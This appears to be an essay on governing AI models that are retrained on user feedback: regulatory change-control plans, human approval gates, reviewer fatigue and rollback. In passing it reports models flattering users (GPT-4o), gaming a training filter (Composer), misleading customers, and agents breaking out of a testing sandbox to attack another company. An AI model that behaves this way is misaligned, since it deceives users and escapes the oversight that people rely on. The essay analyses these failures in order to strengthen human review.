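These rules are law, but the ones for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the ranking program, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date for stand-alone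 systems was 2 August 2026.

Article 111 of the Act also exempts most systems already on sale when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to avoid changing old systems, or to argue that each update is minor. These systems may also never have had an assessment under the Act in which the developer could have specified changes in advance, so the exception for planned changes would be hard to use.

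### Who accepts the plan, and who sets the numbers

Both approaches accept a range of changes in advance, so a regulator doesn't have to approve each update. They differ mainly in who checks that range. In the US, the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU will do the conformity assessment themselves. Those developers could describe their planned changes broadly without an outsider having to review the description before release, though authorities can still investigate later.

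The American advice is also much more detailed. Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU instrument has an equivalent of the FDA's plan and that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still ambiguous, although EU bodies have begun to issue joint guidance for medical devices. But the AI Act is binding, while the FDA's advice is only a recommendation. A maker must still follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it.

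Neither approach specifies which results should trigger an update or a return to the old version. Afdideh and colleagues built software to make such decisions and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The first version of the model detected 72.3% of cases. When a later version detected 70.2%, the software sent it to clinicians for review because it had fallen too far below the first. The software then approved the next version, even though it detected only 69.7%. The thresholds were only illustrative, but the test shows that rules fixed in advance can produce odd decisions.

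A slow decline is also easy to miss after release. Afdideh and colleagues point out that it doesn't count as an adverse event in the FDA's reporting system. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. The recital quoted by the AI Act Explorer defines these as incidents such as deaths, serious damage to health or breaches of fundamental rights. A system that becomes slightly less accurate with every update may never cause an identifiable incident, so regulators would depend on the developer to notice the decline.

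### Could a chatbot have such a plan?

The intensive care alarm has one purpose, so its maker can say in advance that a better version will raise fewer false alarms. OpenAI would find it much harder to write a plan for ChatGPT. "Answer users' requests better" is too vague to test, and a precise list of tasks would soon be out of date, as the rapid growth in requests for images shows.

OpenAI could instead list what must not get worse, such as accuracy in each language, refusals of dangerous requests and willingness to disagree with users. That would be useful, but with a long list, harmless updates would often fail by chance. Suppose the plan has 200 independent tests, and a harmless update has a 5% chance of failing each one. Its chance of passing all 200 is about one in 28,000. If OpenAI cut the chance of a false failure to 0.1% per test, about 82% of harmless updates would pass. But scores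 would have to fall nearly twice as far before a test counted as failed, so the tests would miss more real damage. Bigger tests would help but cost more.

The plan would also miss problems that nobody had thought to test for. A plan written in January 2025 would probably not have included a test for sycophancy, so the GPT-4o update that April, which made the model flatter users, could have passed.

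New abilities are even harder to approve in advance. The alarm's maker needs a new submission because it wants to advertise predictions, and until then doctors have no instructions for using them. Chatbot users can try anything on the day of release, whether or not the developer advertises it. A plan that listed only intended changes would also leave out abilities that appear without specific training, like the virus predictions of Anthropic's models, so the developer would have to search each new version for dangerous abilities as well as run the tests in the plan.

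Advance approval could work even for a system that changes quickly. Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours, and a plan could cover those releases as long as the agent's purpose, tests and limits stayed the same. The plan would no longer cover them once users began asking the agent for a different kind of work.

### Consumer systems that neither regime covers

General chatbots, companion apps, coding assistants, song recommenders and voice assistants that play music are not normally medical devices, and their ordinary uses are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Neither set of rules usually applies to them, so their developers can retrain them on likes, clicks or complaints without an approved plan.

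Other parts of the AI Act do apply to them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, despite the delays for high-risk systems. Chatbots must make clear that users are talking to an AI, and the Act bans some harmful manipulation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments added further prohibited categories. But these rules don't require a developer to get approval before updating a consumer chatbot.

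The same model can be covered by the rules for one use and not for another. A chatbot sold for ranking job applicants is probably high-risk. There are exceptions for limited roles, such as preparing material for a person's assessment. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, which reproduces this part of the Act, shows that a system on the high-risk list doesn't qualify for these exceptions if it profiles people. A developer that claims an exception has to document its reasons before release.

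American law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and a language model can qualify. IntuitionLabs' *Predetermined Change Control Plan* reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, software in which a language model deals directly with patients. But a general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because thousands of people ask it whether two medicines are safe together. If the developer sees those questions in the log and trains the model to answer them more often, more people may come to rely on it for medical advice that neither regime has checked.

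## Where human approval belongs in the loop

The developer of a companion app or a general chatbot usually has no regulator to satisfy before it trains on its users' likes, so it has to decide which changes need a person's approval. It can't have people approve every update, because some products now change several times a day. If people approved only the big launches, nobody would examine most of the effects of user feedback, which build up through small updates.

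### Five gates

The first gate is the choice of which parts of the log the developer trains on. Private chats, coordinated ratings and thanks for a task that failed can be kept out here. But Cursor's rule of dropping examples with invalid tool calls taught Composer to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, though the rule probably looked like routine cleaning. A person should therefore approve the rules for discarding data as well as those for admitting it. Filtering isn't enough by itself, since the simulated booking assistant learned a subtler way to mislead people after a filter removed the openly harmful conversations.

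Another approval step covers what earns a reward and how much. Approvers need to see the whole reward. In the earlier example of the weak business idea, flattery scored higher only when two changes were made together, so anyone who checked either change alone would have approved it.

The developer then decides whether to release the trained checkpoint. This is the first chance to see the combined effect of the changes, so tests can catch a lost skill or a weakened refusal if they cover it.

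Expanding what the system may do, or who may use it, needs separate human approval because it may not involve a new checkpoint. NVIDIA could connect its assistant to the personnel system without changing any weights, and no test of new checkpoints would run.

The last gate is the decision whether to keep a released version in use. It can catch problems the earlier gates missed, but only after some users have encountered them. Any senior person on duty should be able to withdraw a version at once, but restoring it should require a proper review. Permanently retiring a popular model is seldom an emergency, so users like those who campaigned for GPT-4o should get notice.

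### When a person has to approve

Software can approve a change if it can measure the result and mistakes are easy to fix. Users' reactions are a poor measure if users can't see the outcome, or if the harm falls on other people or comes later. The airline customer couldn't see that the agent never cancelled the flights. The owner of a hacked website never rates the answer that helped the attacker, and someone who regrets a message after a week has already given it a thumbs-up. If reactions are easy to fake, whoever controls the most accounts can decide what the model learns. In these cases, a person should approve the data rules, the reward and a separate test that doesn't depend on users' reactions. Software can then release routine updates that pass the test.

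If a change adds an ability or loosens a refusal, a person should approve the change itself before any user gets it. The number of requests doesn't show how many come from attackers, and tests written for the old version won't cover things that version couldn't do. A person should also approve any change that is hard to reverse. An automatic test that passes one in 20 bad updates may be tolerable if the developer can restore yesterday's version, but not if the update helps people write working exploits.

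The table applies these tests to five kinds of change. The entries are judgements, and a developer with different users might reasonably change some of them.

| Change | Can users see the outcome? | Harm to others, or later? | Cheap to forge? | New ability or looser refusal? | Hard to reverse? | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Mostly, but not security holes | Sometimes | Not very | No | No | The reward, data rules and security tests |
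| Chatbot tone | Yes, but flattery can seem honest | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly not | The weight on ratings, and any release that makes the model much more agreeable |
| Medical advice | Often not | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, once someone acts on it | The reference answers, and any release that departs from them |
| New cyber ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The ability itself, and each widening of access |
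| Small language | Fluency yes, facts often not | Sometimes | Yes | Usually not | No | A minimum amount of data, and the speakers who check it |

Chatbot tone is the hardest case. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, which is an argument for letting software release changes in tone without human approval. But some people may have acted on the flattering version's advice before then. The table therefore requires human approval only for large shifts in tone, and someone has to decide what counts as large.

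Ratings in a small language are easy to forge because there are few honest ones to counter them. The developer's staff may also be unable to read the answers, so a sensible approval process includes paying speakers of the language to check them.

A formal risk rating can inform the decision about a new cyber ability without settling it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Someone at OpenAI still had to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

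### Thirty-four checkpoints a week

Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle for Composer, which allows about 34 checkpoints a week. Cursor relies on automatic tests to approve them.

A person couldn't review every checkpoint adequately. Someone working 40 hours a week would have about 70 minutes per checkpoint, enough to read 35 conversations at two minutes each. If a new fault affects one answer in 100, there is about a 30% chance that it appears in those conversations. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 299 conversations, which takes ten hours, or two full cycles, and they would still have to recognise the fault.

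People can do more by approving the rewards and data rules, which change less often, and by setting the limits that the tests enforce. They can also review the updates that fail a test. In the earlier example of a plan with 200 tests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless updates fail at least one test. That is six of the 34, so one reviewer has more than six hours for each. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, nearly every update would go to the reviewer, who would again have only 70 minutes for each.

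Automatic limits can also let a model decline slowly. If each release may lose 0.2 points on a test without failing, a model released 34 times in a week could lose almost seven points. The tests should compare each checkpoint with the last version that a person examined in depth, as well as with the previous release. OpenAI concluded after the GPT-4o rollback that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but nobody can give 34 launches a week the attention that a large launch gets. A weekly examination would let people judge the week's changes as one large change.

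### How well people review

Reviewers with enough time may still become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments in their latest reviews than in their first. Their median response time rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably more because of longer queues than closer reading.

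Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because reviewers commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved, and the main agents in the study all received updates while it ran. Their stronger evidence is a statistical model in which approvals rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If better code were the cause, the date should have mattered more. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. Most reviews still ended without approval.

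Reviewers may also defer to a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

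Supporting evidence can mislead a reviewer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians write down answers to questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with the physicians correcting 110 wrong answers but abandoning 23 right ones. When a physician had been right and the AI wrong, the physician held firm in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, but answering first wasn't enough to prevent the errors. Someone approving a checkpoint could be misled in the same way by an AI-written summary that cites favourable test results.

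The general evidence on automation bias is more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that didn't. Several of the nine used paid crowdworkers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker for experts doing their usual work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of automation bias was 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among American military cadets. Training may explain the cadets' lower rate, or the academy may select people who are less easily swayed. A developer's own experts probably do better than crowdworkers, but the radiologists show that expertise doesn't remove the problem.

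Review gets worse when people are asked to approve too many actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone through under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants people to see only high-impact or uncertain actions. A developer should likewise send its release reviewers only high-impact or uncertain decisions.

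Small details of the review process can also affect decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a release should therefore take no more paperwork than approving it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers, dividing long tasks into shifts, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Yu and colleagues would have a second person check long runs of approvals. A developer could also occasionally give reviewers a deliberately flattering checkpoint to test them. If reviewers approve three out of ten, the approval process isn't working.

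### Pressure to approve

Managers can also overrule a good review, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it put the A/B results for GPT-4o ahead of its expert testers' doubts. Testers may get too little time. Earlier that month, sources told the Financial Times that, to keep pace with competitors, OpenAI had given testers days to examine its model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

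More recently, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, adds that staff accuse management of putting the AI race ahead of safety. These accounts can't show how often managers overrule a specific objection, but they are a reason not to rely on goodwill.

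A formal committee doesn't guarantee independence either. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), the firms' approval boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. HSF Kramer (2021) reports that some boards had not rejected a single change. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, since staff may fix or drop weak proposals before the meeting, but there is little evidence that a board would reject a bad change if it has never rejected any.

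Many industries require someone other than a change's author to approve it. For a model trained on user feedback, the approver should also not be responsible for growth. The team whose targets depend on daily users can present the A/B results but should not decide on the release. A chief executive who overrules the approver should give the board written reasons. When good metrics conflict with expert doubts, the developer can wait a week and investigate, a delay that would have done OpenAI little harm in April 2025.

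### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the harm from a wrong approval by releasing an update to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Most ChatGPT users had the flattering GPT-4o for roughly four days. Releasing it to 1% of them for a week would have resulted in less than a fiftieth as many user-days of exposure.

A staged release works only if someone uses the time to look for problems that ratings don't show. OpenAI's A/B test was already a small release, and people liked the new version. Staff could read a sample of conversations and ask users a week later whether they had followed the advice and how it turned out. Volunteers who sign up for early versions are useful too, but they are probably more enthusiastic than the average user.

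The early stages also have to include enough conversations to reveal rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If an update raised that rate by half, a developer who sampled 10,000 conversations with each version would expect about eight severe cases with the old one and 11 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 conversations each, the developer would expect 76 and 114, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

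If a problem appears, the developer needs a saved checkpoint it can restore quickly. It must also keep reactions to the withdrawn version out of the next round of training, or the thumbs-up people gave to flattery may teach the next model to flatter. But rollback can't take back a working exploit or a message someone has already sent to an ex-partner. Some harm happens before release. Fortune reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some training. For powerful models, a person may therefore need the authority to stop training as well as to withdraw a product.

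### Who should hold the gate

The developer's staff know the system best and can act within hours, so they have to handle most approvals and all emergency withdrawals. But their employer benefits when they approve. Outsiders can better judge questions where the company has a strong interest or lacks knowledge. For example, clinicians should approve medical reference answers, and an independent body should review dangerous abilities.

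Outside checks on the largest developers are still at an early stage. On 3 December 2026, six of them met with US officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by 31 January. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the underlying accord as self-regulation. The controls announced so far focus on problems such as models getting into computer systems unexpectedly, so the auditor might never see a change to the weight given to thumbs ratings.

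The public can help decide how a model should behave by default, even though it can't review checkpoints. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an experiment with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw five to 20 invented requests on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

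The 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so regardless of the Model Spec, it may have favoured answers that people like. OpenAI also chose the requests, and participants had to be able to read English. They judged each answer in isolation, so they could approve of erotica without considering how to keep it from children. That problem later helped delay ChatGPT's adult mode.

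OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that don't show up in individual answers, such as mass political manipulation. The participants' input was advisory, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later published about 15,000 criteria behind the participants' choices, some of which conflict. In a follow-up test with 982 people, scores based on these criteria correctly predicted which of two new answers a person would prefer in a little over 60% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to replace human judgement, but outsiders can now read the criteria and dispute them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went further and fine-tuned a model on principles gathered from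 the public. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and did equally well on language and maths. Any such exercise needs repeating, because teams that OpenAI funded to gather public views found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

### The case against gates

Requiring approval slows a developer down, and the delay can itself cause failures. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Heavy approval processes tended to produce larger, less frequent releases, which carried more risk. The FCA likewise found that frequent releases were associated with fewer incidents.

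This is a good argument against sending every checkpoint to a committee, but a weaker one against the gates proposed here, because both bodies mainly studied faults in ordinary software. An outage is obvious within minutes, whereas the flattering GPT-4o made the usual measures look better. Firms may also release more often because they are well run. DORA recommends automated checks and peer review for routine changes, and leaves trade-offs between speed and business risk to boards. The FCA found that firms with strong governance made more successful changes.

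Delay also does less harm for some changes than for others. Cursor's users lose little if they wait a week for an agent whose edits persist 2% more often. Burmese speakers who wait months for a working assistant may give up on it, so a developer should set deadlines for reviewers as well as for engineers.

The other objection is that gates replace users' judgement with a company's. But the company's judgement is already in the loop. Cursor's engineers, for example, chose the numbers in Tab's reward without a user vote. A gate at least makes a named person responsible for such choices. Users can still make choices that affect only themselves, such as selecting a warmer personality in the settings.

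The objection has force when a company blocks something for commercial reasons and calls it safety, or when its approvers all share the same outlook. Publishing the reasons for a decision would help users challenge it. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o a week after release. If it had published them on the first day, users would have known what to look for.
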